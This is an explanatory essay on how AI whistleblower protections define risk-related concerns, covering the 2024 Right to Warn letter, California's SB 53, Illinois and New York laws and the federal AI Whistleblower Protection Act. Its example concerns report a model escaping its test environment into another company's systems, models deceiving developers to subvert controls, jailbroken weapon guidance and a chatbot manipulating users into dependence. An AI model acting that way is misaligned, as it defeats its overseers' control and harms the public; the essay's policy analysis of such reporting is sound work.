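# How broadly AI whistleblower protections should define risk-related concerns

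## The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter and the dispute over its breadth

Whistleblower protection is law or company policy that prohibits an employer from punishing a worker who reports wrongdoing or danger. The punishment, called retaliation, can be dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit or the loss of shares in the company. A worker who suffers it can usually sue or complain to a government agency, and ask for compensation or for the job back. A whistleblower rule has to define which workers it covers, who may receive their reports (the recipients) and which subjects they may report (the protected concerns). Lawyers call the full range of protected concerns the rule's material scope. Material scope is disputed at the companies that build the most advanced AI systems because much of what worries their staff breaks no law.

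Retaliation is common, at least in the cases that become known. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and found retaliation in 57 to 67% of them. The range reflects cases where the record was unclear. Such lists favour famous people whose reports succeeded, so the figure may not hold for whistleblowers in general.

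### The violation-only rule

No general federal law protects whistleblowers in the American private sector. Congress has passed separate statutes for particular industries, such as railways and food processing, and the states have their own laws. California matters most for AI because most leading developers have their headquarters there. Its main statute, *§ 1102.5* of the California Labor Code (2026), protects an employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" that information discloses a breach of a statute, rule or regulation. The employee may take the information to a government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but the statute does not list newspapers.

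Under this test of reasonable belief, an employee can be wrong and still be protected, as long as a sensible person in the same position would accept their grounds. But the belief has to concern a breach of law, which makes section 1102.5 a violation-only rule. CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a notice that a Californian state university displays for its staff, adds only unsafe working conditions that threaten the health or safety of employees, not danger to the public at large.

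A violation-only rule has several advantages. Legislators have already decided that the conduct is wrong, the employer can look up the standard in advance, and a judge can compare the report with a text. The rule suits heavily regulated industries, but AI had almost no regulation in 2024 and still has little. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research group LawAI, gives the example of a company whose own safety tests show that its model, after a little "jailbreaking", can give extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway. A tester who wants to tell the government has no protection under section 1102.5 unless the release broke some law. A court might still decide that firing the tester offended public policy, but LawAI notes that such rulings are hard to predict, and the tester needs to know beforehand.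 California has since passed SB 53, an AI statute that protects reports of some catastrophic risks.

The gap matters more because outsiders can't easily fill it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises insiders, points out that employees can detect new risks far better than a regulator could, but that the usual statutes require them to name a violation "when no law exists to violate".

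### OpenAI's exit agreements

Contracts can also silence workers. In April 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, resigned because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. OpenAI asked him to sign exit papers promising not to criticise the company (a non-disparagement clause). In a statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI #8*, Kokotajlo wrote that refusing would have cost him his vested equity, the shares he had already earned, within 60 days. He refused, even though the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. The press put their value at $1.7 to $2 million.

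Few people outside OpenAI had heard of the clause, because the papers also forbade signers to mention that the papers existed. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study of the affair, the news site Vox published the terms on 17 May 2024, and the next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then dropped the clause from its standard papers and promised to release former staff from it, except where the obligation was mutual. But some former employees received an email stating only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, was released from the clause but noticed that he apparently still had to keep its existence secret, so he asked the company for permission to mention it. The law had not changed, as LawAI observes, and any AI company could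 still draft similar papers.

### What the letter asks for

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from DeepMind. Seven gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI; Ramana Kumar, formerly of DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. All four signers then employed at OpenAI stayed anonymous. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Nanda said separately that he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers, and that he signed because he believed any company trying to build human-level AI should earn the public's trust.

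The signers describe risks ranging from "the further entrenchment of existing inequalities" to manipulation and misinformation to a loss of control over autonomous AI systems that could result in human extinction. They write that companies know a great deal about their systems' capabilities and the adequacy of their own protective measures, but have only weak duties to share this information. Their complaint against the violation-only rule is that ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks are not yet regulated. The signers ask companies to commit to four principles rather than asking legislators to change the rule.

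| Principle | What the company would promise | Who could hear the concern | Confidential information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No agreement that bans criticism over risk-related concerns, and no interference with vested equity in response to such criticism | Anyone | No permission to reveal it |
| 2 | A verifiably anonymous process for raising risk-related concerns | The board, regulators and an independent expert organisation | May pass inside the process, by implication |
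| 3 | A culture of open criticism | The public, as well as the recipients under principle 2 | Trade secrets and other intellectual property stay protected |
| 4 | No retaliation for publishing risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed | The public | Yes, but no more than necessary |

The letter's principles 1 and 3 cover criticism that reveals no company secrets. Principle 2 would create an anonymous process for raising concerns, and principle 4 would let employees publish company secrets if that process fails. The signers accept that employees should use an adequate anonymous process first, once one exists. Until then, they write, employees should remain free to take their concerns to the public.

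Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who went on to work at the AI evaluation group METR, wrote at the time that a non-disparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public information, because a confidentiality agreement already bars employees from disclosing anything they learned on the inside. A company could therefore honour principle 1 in full while its staff revealed very little that outsiders could not have worked out for themselves, which helps explain why the signers also wanted principle 4.

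The signers use "risk-related" six times in the four principles but never define it. They give no minimum size of harm and no list of hazards, and they do not say whether a worker needs good evidence or just a sincere worry. The sentence about inequality, manipulation and extinction is the nearest thing to a definition, but it describes how far the risks extend. The conditions in principle 4 are loose too, because someone would have to judge whether a process had "failed", and the signers do not name anyone to do it.

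### The dispute

Some early critics wanted a different letter. Casey Newton, in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, complained that the signers offered few details and did not connect their fears to any product or decision. The only specific charge he found, in an accompanying newspaper interview, was that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The computer scientist Kristian Hammond, in *The Open Letter*, had expected warnings about bias, misinformation and loss of control and was baffled to find a text about non-disclosure agreements. Newton's complaint has some merit, but the signers' main point was that their contracts kept them from giving details.

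Joshua Achiam, of OpenAI, objected to the request itself. In a reply to the signers that Mowshowitz reproduces, he called the spirit of the letter sensible and agreed that whistleblower protections have to exist in some form, but he called the policy "arbitrarily broad and underdefined". He argued that it would in effect let safety staff disclose whatever they liked on their own judgement, and that confidential information from a leading AI company can be dangerous in the wrong hands, however good the motive for releasing it. Staff had always been free to talk in public about catastrophic risk, he wrote, with their leaders' support, as long as they did not share confidential information. If safety researchers claimed a right to break that condition, he argued, product teams would stop inviting them to the meetings where they could do some good.

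Amanda Askell, of Anthropic, disagreed with Achiam about the meetings. She replied that colleagues had sought her view of a launch, knowing she might delay or stop it, because they trusted her to be reasonable and did not want to launch with a serious problem. This is one person's experience at one company, though it does show that the power to object need not shut a researcher out. But Askell was describing objections raised in meetings, while Achiam was worried about what happens afterwards, outside them.

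In explaining the letter, Hilton said he wanted the public to be able to tell whether AI companies keep their promises on safety, security, governance and ethics. His example was OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for testing its models for severe risks. He thought it was well drafted but worried that a team under commercial pressure might not get enough time to run the tests, and that its members would have nobody to tell except the company. He hoped for support from researchers on fairness and accountability, advocates of open-source software, and people worried about catastrophe, groups that do not always get along. He wrote that the issues were not "specific to any one flavor of risk or harm".

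That explains the breadth as a deliberate choice, and a sensible one for building a coalition, but it doesn't define "risk-related". Hilton's own example, a breach of the company's published commitments, suggests a much narrower standard. Both an employee and a judge could check a concern against it. The drawback is that the company writes those commitments, so it can avoid being held to them by promising less.

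In Mowshowitz's summary, Saunders and Ziegler say the aim was a procedure for raising concerns that people would actually use, and that a company like OpenAI would probably not build one unless it faced consequences for failing to. On this reading, principle 4 works mainly as a threat. If a company sets up a decent channel under principle 2, staff should seldom publish its secrets, because the signers agree that staff must go through the channel first.

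Mowshowitz took a position between the two sides. He thought the first three principles ought to be uncontroversial, although he wished the companies luck with the culture of open criticism. He rejected the fourth as written. He considered it "not at all carte blanche", but thought the threat of leaks would do a lot of damage and doubted that any company's promise not to retaliate against a leaker would be believable. He preferred to keep the rule against leaking and expect people to break it in an extreme case and accept the consequences. He still thought it reasonable to ask, at a minimum, that companies not sue or blacklist someone for raising the alarm.

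### Two complaints in one

"Too broad" can mean that the letter would protect reports on too many subjects, or that it would give people too much freedom in what they disclose and to whom. A rule can be broad in one respect and narrow in the other. For example, a company might run a confidential hotline that accepts any concern, or it might let staff publish internal documents, but only about a hazard that could kill thousands.

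Achiam's phrase covers both meanings, but his remedy addresses only disclosure. He would have accepted something scoped around "discussions of risk without confidential material". Mowshowitz accepts principles 1 to 3, which use the same undefined adjective, "risk-related", as principle 4, so he cannot be objecting to the range of subjects. Nobody in the exchange he collected names a subject that should be excluded.

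The vagueness is still a defect, and it may hurt employees more than employers. A company that wants to punish someone can argue that the concern was not "risk-related", and the employee has no definition to cite in response. The defect is worst under principle 4. Read literally, it lets an employee who believes that a product entrenches inequality, and has tried other channels without success, publish confidential documents on the same terms as one who believes that humans are losing control of a model. Few people would want the bar to be equally low for both. One fix, which the letter does not include, is to narrow the range of subjects as the disclosure becomes more damaging, so that employees could raise almost any concern in a confidential report but go public only about grave dangers.

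OpenAI has since adopted a list of subjects about as wide as the letter's. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that the company's products, models or services could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society. Examples include biased outputs, features that could enable misinformation, and breaches of the Preparedness Framework. A concern is in good faith if the person raising it reasonably believes it needs more attention. Staff may use internal channels, one of them anonymous, or go to government agencies and legislators. A safety concern leads to a review but not a formal investigation. The policy promises protection from retaliation, but AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found nothing in the text to establish that staff could enforce this promise beyond their existing statutory rights. Anthropic's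 published policy is narrower. It covers suspected noncompliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) notes that separate policies, unpublished at the time, covered other misconduct. Anthropic staff can also make safety suggestions in a general forum and report harmful uses of its services through an emergency channel, but the anonymous safety channel is only for potential breaches of the scaling policy.

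Disclosure to outside organisations remains in dispute. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026) report in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary that sides with the researchers. All three dispute the charge. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, in an investigation of a security incident, and Balesni says the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three write that colleagues must now guess what is allowed. OpenAI's policy gives those colleagues only limited help. Its "outside authorities" are public bodies, and it lists unauthorised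 disclosure to third parties as an example of misconduct. The 2024 signers had asked for "an appropriate independent organization" to be among the recipients of concerns, but the policy leaves out that kind of body.

### Five example concerns

The following five reports are illustrations. Some resemble real events, but the relevant facts are the ones given first in each item.

1. **Evading controls.** During internal testing, a model gets round the controls that its developer has placed on it. Nobody has been hurt. An employee thinks the company is not taking the episode seriously. In 2026 an OpenAI model went further than this: Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount how it broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

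2. **Explosives.** Internal tests show that a model, after a little jailbreaking, gives extremely effective guidance on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. The company keeps the result to itself and makes false public statements about its tests. The example is LawAI's.

3. **Poorly secured weights.** An employee finds that outsiders could steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone who holds them to run it. Leopold Aschenbrenner says he wrote a memo at OpenAI about the danger of such theft by foreign spies, shared it with the board after a major security incident, and received an official warning for doing so. OpenAI later fired him and cited a leak. By his account, the company told him that the memo was the reason he was fired and not just warned.

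4. **A manipulative chatbot.** A chatbot feature manipulates its users, children among them, into emotional dependence. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* describes a similar case, in which an employee reports that models can foster emotional attachment and contribute to psychotic episodes. Sayidali and colleagues mention an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of raising child-safety concerns about a planned launch. OpenAI denied any connection and said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies.

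5. **Inequality.** An internal study finds that a product deepens existing inequality. The effect follows income and not race or sex, so it is probably not discrimination of a kind that the law forbids. The company does not publish the study.

Under a violation-only rule, each of these employees would first have to identify a law the company might have broken. In the explosives case, the false statements could be a violation if they misled investors or customers, but the danger itself would not be.

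The letter's wording covers all five cases. Three match risks the signers name: the model that evades controls (loss of control), the chatbot (manipulation) and the inequality study. The signers don't mention explosives or theft, but they do complain that companies withhold what they know about their systems' capabilities and the adequacy of their protective measures. That complaint covers the hidden test results and the poorly secured weights.

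## California's SB 53: only catastrophes above a set size

The signers of the 2024 letter never settled how serious a "risk-related" concern had to be. California's legislators set a threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom signed their law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of the act concerns what these companies must publish and report about their models, but it also includes whistleblower rules.

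### The definition

Under the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107*, a catastrophic risk has to meet four conditions:

1. The risk is "foreseeable and material" and comes from the way a company develops, stores, uses or deploys a model.
2. The company's activity would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to property damage or loss of more than $1 billion.
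3. All of that harm would come from a single incident.
4. In that incident the model does at least one of three things. It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Or it acts with no meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it evades the control of its developer or user.

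SB 53 excludes some risks even if they meet all four conditions. It excludes risks from information a model outputs if the same information is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model's own contribution was not material. Finally, it excludes lawful activity of the federal government. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) objects that lawful government activity can also be deadly, citing the atomic tests in Nevada.

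Section 1107.1 of the code, which FindLaw reproduces, protects an employee who reports a catastrophic risk only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the risk makes the company's work a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. Other American statutes use almost the same phrase as their whole test, with no minimum number of victims, but SB 53 makes it an additional requirement. Someone who thinks that building ever larger models will lead to disaster, but cannot point to a particular model or decision, would probably fail it. Read literally, the phrase also weakens the $1 billion alternative. A model that could steal $2 billion on its own without hurting anyone would be a catastrophic risk by definition, but it is hard to call that a danger to public health or safety.

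### Two routes to protection

SB 53 gives employees two ways to qualify, and the definition above governs only one of them directly.

The catastrophic-risk route is for dangers that break no law, and only "covered employees" can use it. These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which include harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries after a loss of control, and theft of model weights that leads to injury or loss of property. Contractors do not qualify. Covered employees may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with power to investigate. It is unclear which employees are covered. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a study by the Institute for Law & AI, points out that anyone working on information security arguably helps to prevent the theft of weights, so a broad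 reading could include a large share of a company's staff. A narrow reading could include only part of the safety team, and a court may have to decide which applies.

Every employee can report a breach of law under California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5, which SB 53 leaves intact. SB 53 adds new legal duties whose breach employees can report. A clause that Counsel Stack reproduces bars frontier developers from materially misleading people about the catastrophic risks their models pose or the steps they take to manage them. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. Breaking their own framework can cost them up to $1 million per violation.

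This second set of duties lets employees report many things that they could not report as a catastrophic risk. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every model for help with biological weapons before release, and managers skip the test to meet a launch date. An engineer who notices only has to compare the promise with what happened. She doesn't need to belong to the safety team or estimate how many people might die. In 2024, Jacob Hilton worried that a company might rush the safety tests it had promised. An employee could now report that as a breach. LawAI counts this as the act's major success.

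But this route has limits. A false statement is not a breach if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The ban covers statements about catastrophic risk, so the 50-person threshold still applies indirectly. Companies also write their own frameworks, and the act lists the topics these must address but sets no standards they must meet. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Whistleblower Protections Comments*, warned California's advisers that a law protecting only reports of broken company policies would "perversely discourage companies from adopting strong internal policies". SB 53 protects other reports by covered employees too, but for everyone else it comes fairly close to such a law, at least where no other statute applies.

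### How the wording narrowed

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had tried a stronger bill, SB 1047, the year before. According to the San Francisco Public Press, SB 1047 would have protected employees, contractors, advisers and board members who reported any risk of serious harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, *SB 53*, describes the clause more narrowly, as a right to report noncompliance to the Labor Commissioner or the Attorney General. The two accounts overlap because SB 1047 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so an employee who reported such a risk would often have been reporting noncompliance as well.

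Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it targeted only the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security. He then asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report suggested that legislators consider extending protection beyond reports of legal violations. SB 53 did so from the start, but amendments changed its terms considerably.

| | Draft of March 2025 | Draft of July 2025 | Signed text |
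|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 100, cut to 50 in committee | More than 50 |
| Link between the harms | None required | A single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | Any | Any that a model conducts or assists | Only those without meaningful human oversight |
| What the employee must reasonably believe | The company's activities pose a critical risk | They pose a catastrophic risk | They pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk |
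| Who may report a danger | Employees, officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers in risk roles | Employees, contractors and outside organisations that assess risk | Covered employees |

The change to the death-toll threshold, which gets most of the attention, is the only one that favoured whistleblowers. The other changes worked against them, and most came late. The Public Press found that dozens of lines affecting whistleblowers changed between 2 and 5 September 2025, about a week before the final votes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal of contractors and the narrower definitions among changes made "to address opposition concerns".

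It is not known who asked for which change. Wiener told the Public Press that he could not recall the details, and his spokesperson declined to name the people involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters from dozens of organisations but no direct communications with Wiener's office. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm that insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. Two early supporters, the Signals Network and Oakland Privacy, regretted the result.

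SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic risk, meaning harm that has not happened yet. The Public Press makes the law look worse than it is by reporting that, short of a predicted catastrophe, employees have protection only after someone has been hurt. It confuses catastrophic risks with critical safety incidents, a term the law uses to determine which employees are covered. Most of those incidents do involve actual harm.

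### The threshold in numbers

Suppose a covered employee reports that a model acting on its own could kill 49 people in one attack. The report would fail the size condition, as LawAI complains, because the law requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in total. A risk of 49 deaths and two serious injuries would meet the condition.

If the employee foresees three separate incidents with 30 deaths each, the risk does not qualify, because no single incident passes 50 deaths even though the total is 90. Under the July draft, the employee could have argued that the three belonged to one "scheme, or course of conduct". Under the signed text, the employee can argue only that they are a single incident.

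It is harder to say whether the law covers a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths. The expected toll is 100 deaths, but the statute does not use expected tolls and sets no minimum probability. The outcome is far above 50 deaths, so coverage depends on whether a 1% risk is "material" and the danger "substantial". A court could easily find that they are. At 0.1% the expected toll falls to 10, and the employee would still have an arguable case. An employee who is certain that 49 people will die has no case, because the law in effect sorts dangers by the size of the worst outcome.

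In the last case, a criminal gang directs a model to attack a power grid, causing 200 deaths and $5 billion in damage. The definition excludes this attack because humans direct it, though both earlier drafts would have included it. LawAI notes that the gap exists "no matter how large the scale". An employee might still use the breach-of-law route if the company had broken a promise in its framework about cyberattacks.

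The test is reasonable belief, so an employee who had good grounds to expect 60 deaths is still protected even if the true figure turns out to be 40.

### The five example concerns

The model that evades its controls matches one of the three listed kinds of conduct, but a covered employee would also need grounds to think that this particular model, once out of control, could cause harm above the threshold in one incident. The employee would have no hope of showing this for a weak model, but could argue it for one able to break into other companies' systems. The breach-of-law route may be easier to argue. A company must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days if a model deceives it to subvert its controls, as long as this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the company misses the deadline, any employee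 may report the breach.

Conventional explosives are not on the list of weapons, so the explosives case doesn't qualify as a catastrophic risk even if thousands could die. It might still qualify because the company made false statements about its tests, depending on what the company claimed. A false claim that the model refuses to help with explosives doesn't concern catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. But falsely claiming that the model's safeguards withstand jailbreaking could be a breach, since the same safeguards are supposed to stop people from making biological weapons.

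Poorly secured weights fit the definition only indirectly. The definition covers storing a model, but theft of the weights is not among the three kinds of conduct. The employee would have to argue that thieves could use the model for, say, a biological weapon. The argument fails if the thieves would use it for cyberattacks they direct themselves. The breach-of-law route is much better here, because a large developer's framework must describe how it protects unreleased weights, and any employee may report that the developer is not following it.

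Neither the manipulative chatbot nor the inequality study counts as a catastrophic risk under SB 53. Emotional dependence harms people one at a time, and neither manipulation nor inequality is a listed kind of conduct. The employees can't rely on SB 53's duties either, because a company that hides its inequality study breaks no promise about catastrophic risk. As before 2026, both employees would need to find some other law that the company might have broken.

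### Reasons for a narrow definition

LawAI notes that limiting the catastrophic-risk route to covered employees should make reports better informed, because these employees are likely to be best placed to judge such risks. That is a fair argument for restricting who may report, but it does little to justify the 50-person threshold. The threshold won't stop a careless employee who predicts thousands of deaths, but it is likely to make a careful one hesitate if they think the toll could be anywhere from 20 to 80.

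Another reason for a narrow definition is that it can help a bill become law, and a vetoed bill protects no one. SB 1047 faced 165 industry opponents, by the Public Press's count, and was vetoed. SB 53 had Anthropic's support and passed the Assembly by 45 votes to 7, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025). It is hard to know how much the whistleblower changes helped, because the same round of amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropped independent audits, and several trade associations still opposed the bill days before the vote.

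Gandhi's own defence, given to the Public Press, was that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly, and that companies wanted to keep their trade secrets and avoid being "dragged in public or in private". This would be a stronger argument if SB 53 protected leaks to the press. It protects reports to officials and within the company, and reports to the Attorney General are exempt from California's public records law. Covering more subjects would not put more secrets in the newspapers, though officials would have to spend time reading more confidential reports.

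The best argument for the definition is that it matches the company's other duties. Large developers have to assess catastrophic risks, publish summaries of the assessments and explain how they manage the risks, so a covered employee can often start from the company's own analysis. But Ganz and Koch point out in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that a company has no duty to update its assessment when someone discovers a new risk. An employee concerned about a new risk therefore has to work out its scale alone.

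LawAI's main objection is strongest here. It calls catastrophic risk a "high and difficult-to-calculate bar" and expects it to deter reporting, since AI risks are novel and nobody can say exactly how much harm will follow. The reasonable-belief test reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because an employee deciding whether to risk a career can't be sure what a judge will later find reasonable. Large developers must also provide an internal channel where covered employees can report anonymously if they act in good faith, but the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause. An employee who uses the channel honestly but with little evidence may have no claim under the new section if the company identifies them and retaliates.

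In *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative proposed advisory services to help employees judge the "risk scale" before they report, with legal protection for the consultation too. These services would help employees estimate the size of a risk, but they would not help an employee who honestly estimates that the harm would fall just below the bill's threshold.

### Illinois and New York

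Illinois copied California's definition almost word for word. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, with approval from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* reports. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same threshold, three kinds of conduct and limit to covered employees as California's. It also lets those employees report to the state's emergency management agency. The whistleblower rules take effect on 1 January 2027.

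Illinois differs from California in its general Whistleblower Act, which already protects good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger with no minimum number of victims. An Illinois employee therefore often doesn't need to meet the 50-person threshold. SB 315 also adds a clause to that act protecting employees who disclose a violation of the new AI law in good faith. The clause doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure, and METR concludes that it may protect disclosure to the press or the public. If courts agree, an Illinois employee could tell a newspaper that a company had broken its own safety framework, a right that SB 53 doesn't give Californians.

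New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, protected employees and contractors who reported risks. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December, and the Public Press reports that New York will now rely on its existing whistleblower law, which has no minimum number of victims. METR's comparison table lists the act's obligations as the "same" as SB 53's, which would include whistleblower protection, but METR does not discuss the New York act separately. The Public Press account is more specific and probably more reliable. If it is right, New York's existing law lets AI employees report a wider range of dangers than SB 53 does.

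### What California will review

The first official figures on SB 53 are due on 1 January 2027, when the Attorney General must give the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary of reports from covered employees. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists this as a yearly duty. The summary won't include reports of breaches that other employees make under the general statute, or people who didn't report because they decided their concern was too small.

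From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the act's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but not its definition of "catastrophic risk". Only the legislature could change the threshold, and Wiener said in November 2025 that he had no plans to update the law.

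## The federal bill and the test of substantial and specific danger

An older American test protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if no one has broken the law. Congress adopted the phrase for federal employees in 1978 and kept it in the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers only government staff. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill now before Congress, would apply a version of the test to private companies that work with AI.

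Two states already apply the substantial and specific danger test to private employers. New York's Labor Law 740 once required both a danger and an actual breach of law, but since January 2022 a reasonable belief in either has been enough. Employees may report to a supervisor or a public body, but they generally have to try to notify the employer before going to a public body, unless the danger is imminent and serious. The Illinois Whistleblower Act has had a similar rule since January 2025 and requires only a good-faith belief. Sayidali and colleagues overlook Illinois when they write that states mostly protect only reports of illegality and name New York as the one exception.

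### How courts apply the test

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit gave the leading decision in 2008, in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, told a *Washington Post* reporter and a congressional staffer that her force had too little money and too few officers to protect the public. The department removed her from her post. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears such cases, rejected her retaliation claim, reasoning that she had merely disagreed with a budget decision. In its view, the law protected a policy disagreement only if reasonable people could not debate the policy.

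The court ruled that the Board had wrongly applied the standard for gross mismanagement, a separate category in the act. Any police budget trades one risk against another, so an employer could describe almost any warning about staffing as a policy disagreement. The judges distinguished the policy decision from its consequences, so Chambers could disagree with the budget and also disclose a danger that resulted from it. The Board should have asked whether that danger was substantial and specific. Congress wrote much the same distinction into the act in 2012.

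The court listed three factors:

1. How likely the harm is. A danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" does not qualify.
2. When the harm may occur. Harm in the near future counts for much more than harm in the distant future.
3. How bad the consequences would be.

The first two affect whether a danger is specific, and the third affects whether it is substantial. The judges also cited two examples from a 1978 Senate report. An Environmental Protection Agency employee who complains that the agency isn't doing enough for the environment is not protected, but a nuclear engineer who reports that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate is protected.

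The case returned to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit two years later, in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), and this time the court went through some of her statements one by one. It protected her remark that accidents had increased on a parkway where two officers often patrolled instead of the recommended four, because she had named a harm, its cause and a place, and the harm had already happened. It did not protect her disclosure that she had asked for $8 million more for the next year, because the figure alone revealed no danger. In January 2011, more than seven years after she had spoken to the newspaper, the Board ordered the government to reinstate her with back pay, as JURIST's *Employee protection board orders reinstatement of US Park Police chief* (2011) reports.

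A danger can be substantial and specific before it has harmed anyone. The judges cited an earlier case in which a designer of body armour reported that real mines were far more powerful than the ones he had been told to design for. He could explain in detail why soldiers were likely to die. An AI tester who shows that a safeguard fails against attacks that criminals already use would be in a similar position.

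Courts would probably borrow these factors for AI cases. A warning about a fairly small but likely harm would satisfy them much more easily than one about a remote chance of an enormous harm. A well-founded warning that a model will kill 49 people would pass easily, though 49 deaths fall below SB 53's threshold. An employee who warned of human extinction, the gravest risk in the 2024 letter, would have difficulty meeting the test without pointing to a particular model and explaining how the harm might come about soon.

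### The bill's three protected concerns

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, S. 1792, in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The House version is H.R. 3460. According to Grassley's office, he had written to Sam Altman the year before about OpenAI's restrictive agreements. The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, who may report any of three things.

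An **AI security vulnerability** is any security lapse that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire emerging AI technology, by theft or otherwise. The employee doesn't have to show that someone acquiring the technology would hurt anyone. The technology must be at or above the state of the art at the time, so a lapse involving an old model may not count.

A breach of federal law counts if it is related to AI or happens while someone develops, deploys or uses AI. This rule covers only violations, but it applies to every federal statute and regulation.

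The third concern is a **failure to "appropriately respond"** to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The bill adds national security to the wording it shares with the Whistleblower Protection Act. This could help an employee worried about a foreign government's use of a model, where the harm to any particular person is hard to describe.

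A reasonable belief is enough for all three. The employee may go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to act. An employee who suffers retaliation first complains to the Department of Labor and can go to federal court if the department has not decided within 180 days. Employees who win get their jobs back and twice their lost pay. No contract can waive these rights.

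### What counts as an appropriate response

The words "appropriately respond" have drawn the most criticism. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) find no precedent for them in federal whistleblower law. Their paper for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, argues that an employee would have to establish both that there was a danger and that the company's response was inadequate. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, and courts could take years to settle the definition. Meanwhile an employer could point to any response, "however cosmetic or insufficient", and argue that the employee has no protection.

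Suppose the company in the explosives case adds a filter that blocks the exact prompts its testers used, but slightly different wording still gets the same dangerous guidance. A tester tells the Department of Justice, and the company fires her. In court, the company produces a dated record of the new filter and a manager's email calling the problem solved. The tester then has to argue about the quality of the filter, perhaps without access to the company's later test results. If the bill protected reports of the danger itself, as Gitau and colleagues propose, the filter would matter only to the extent that it reduced the danger.

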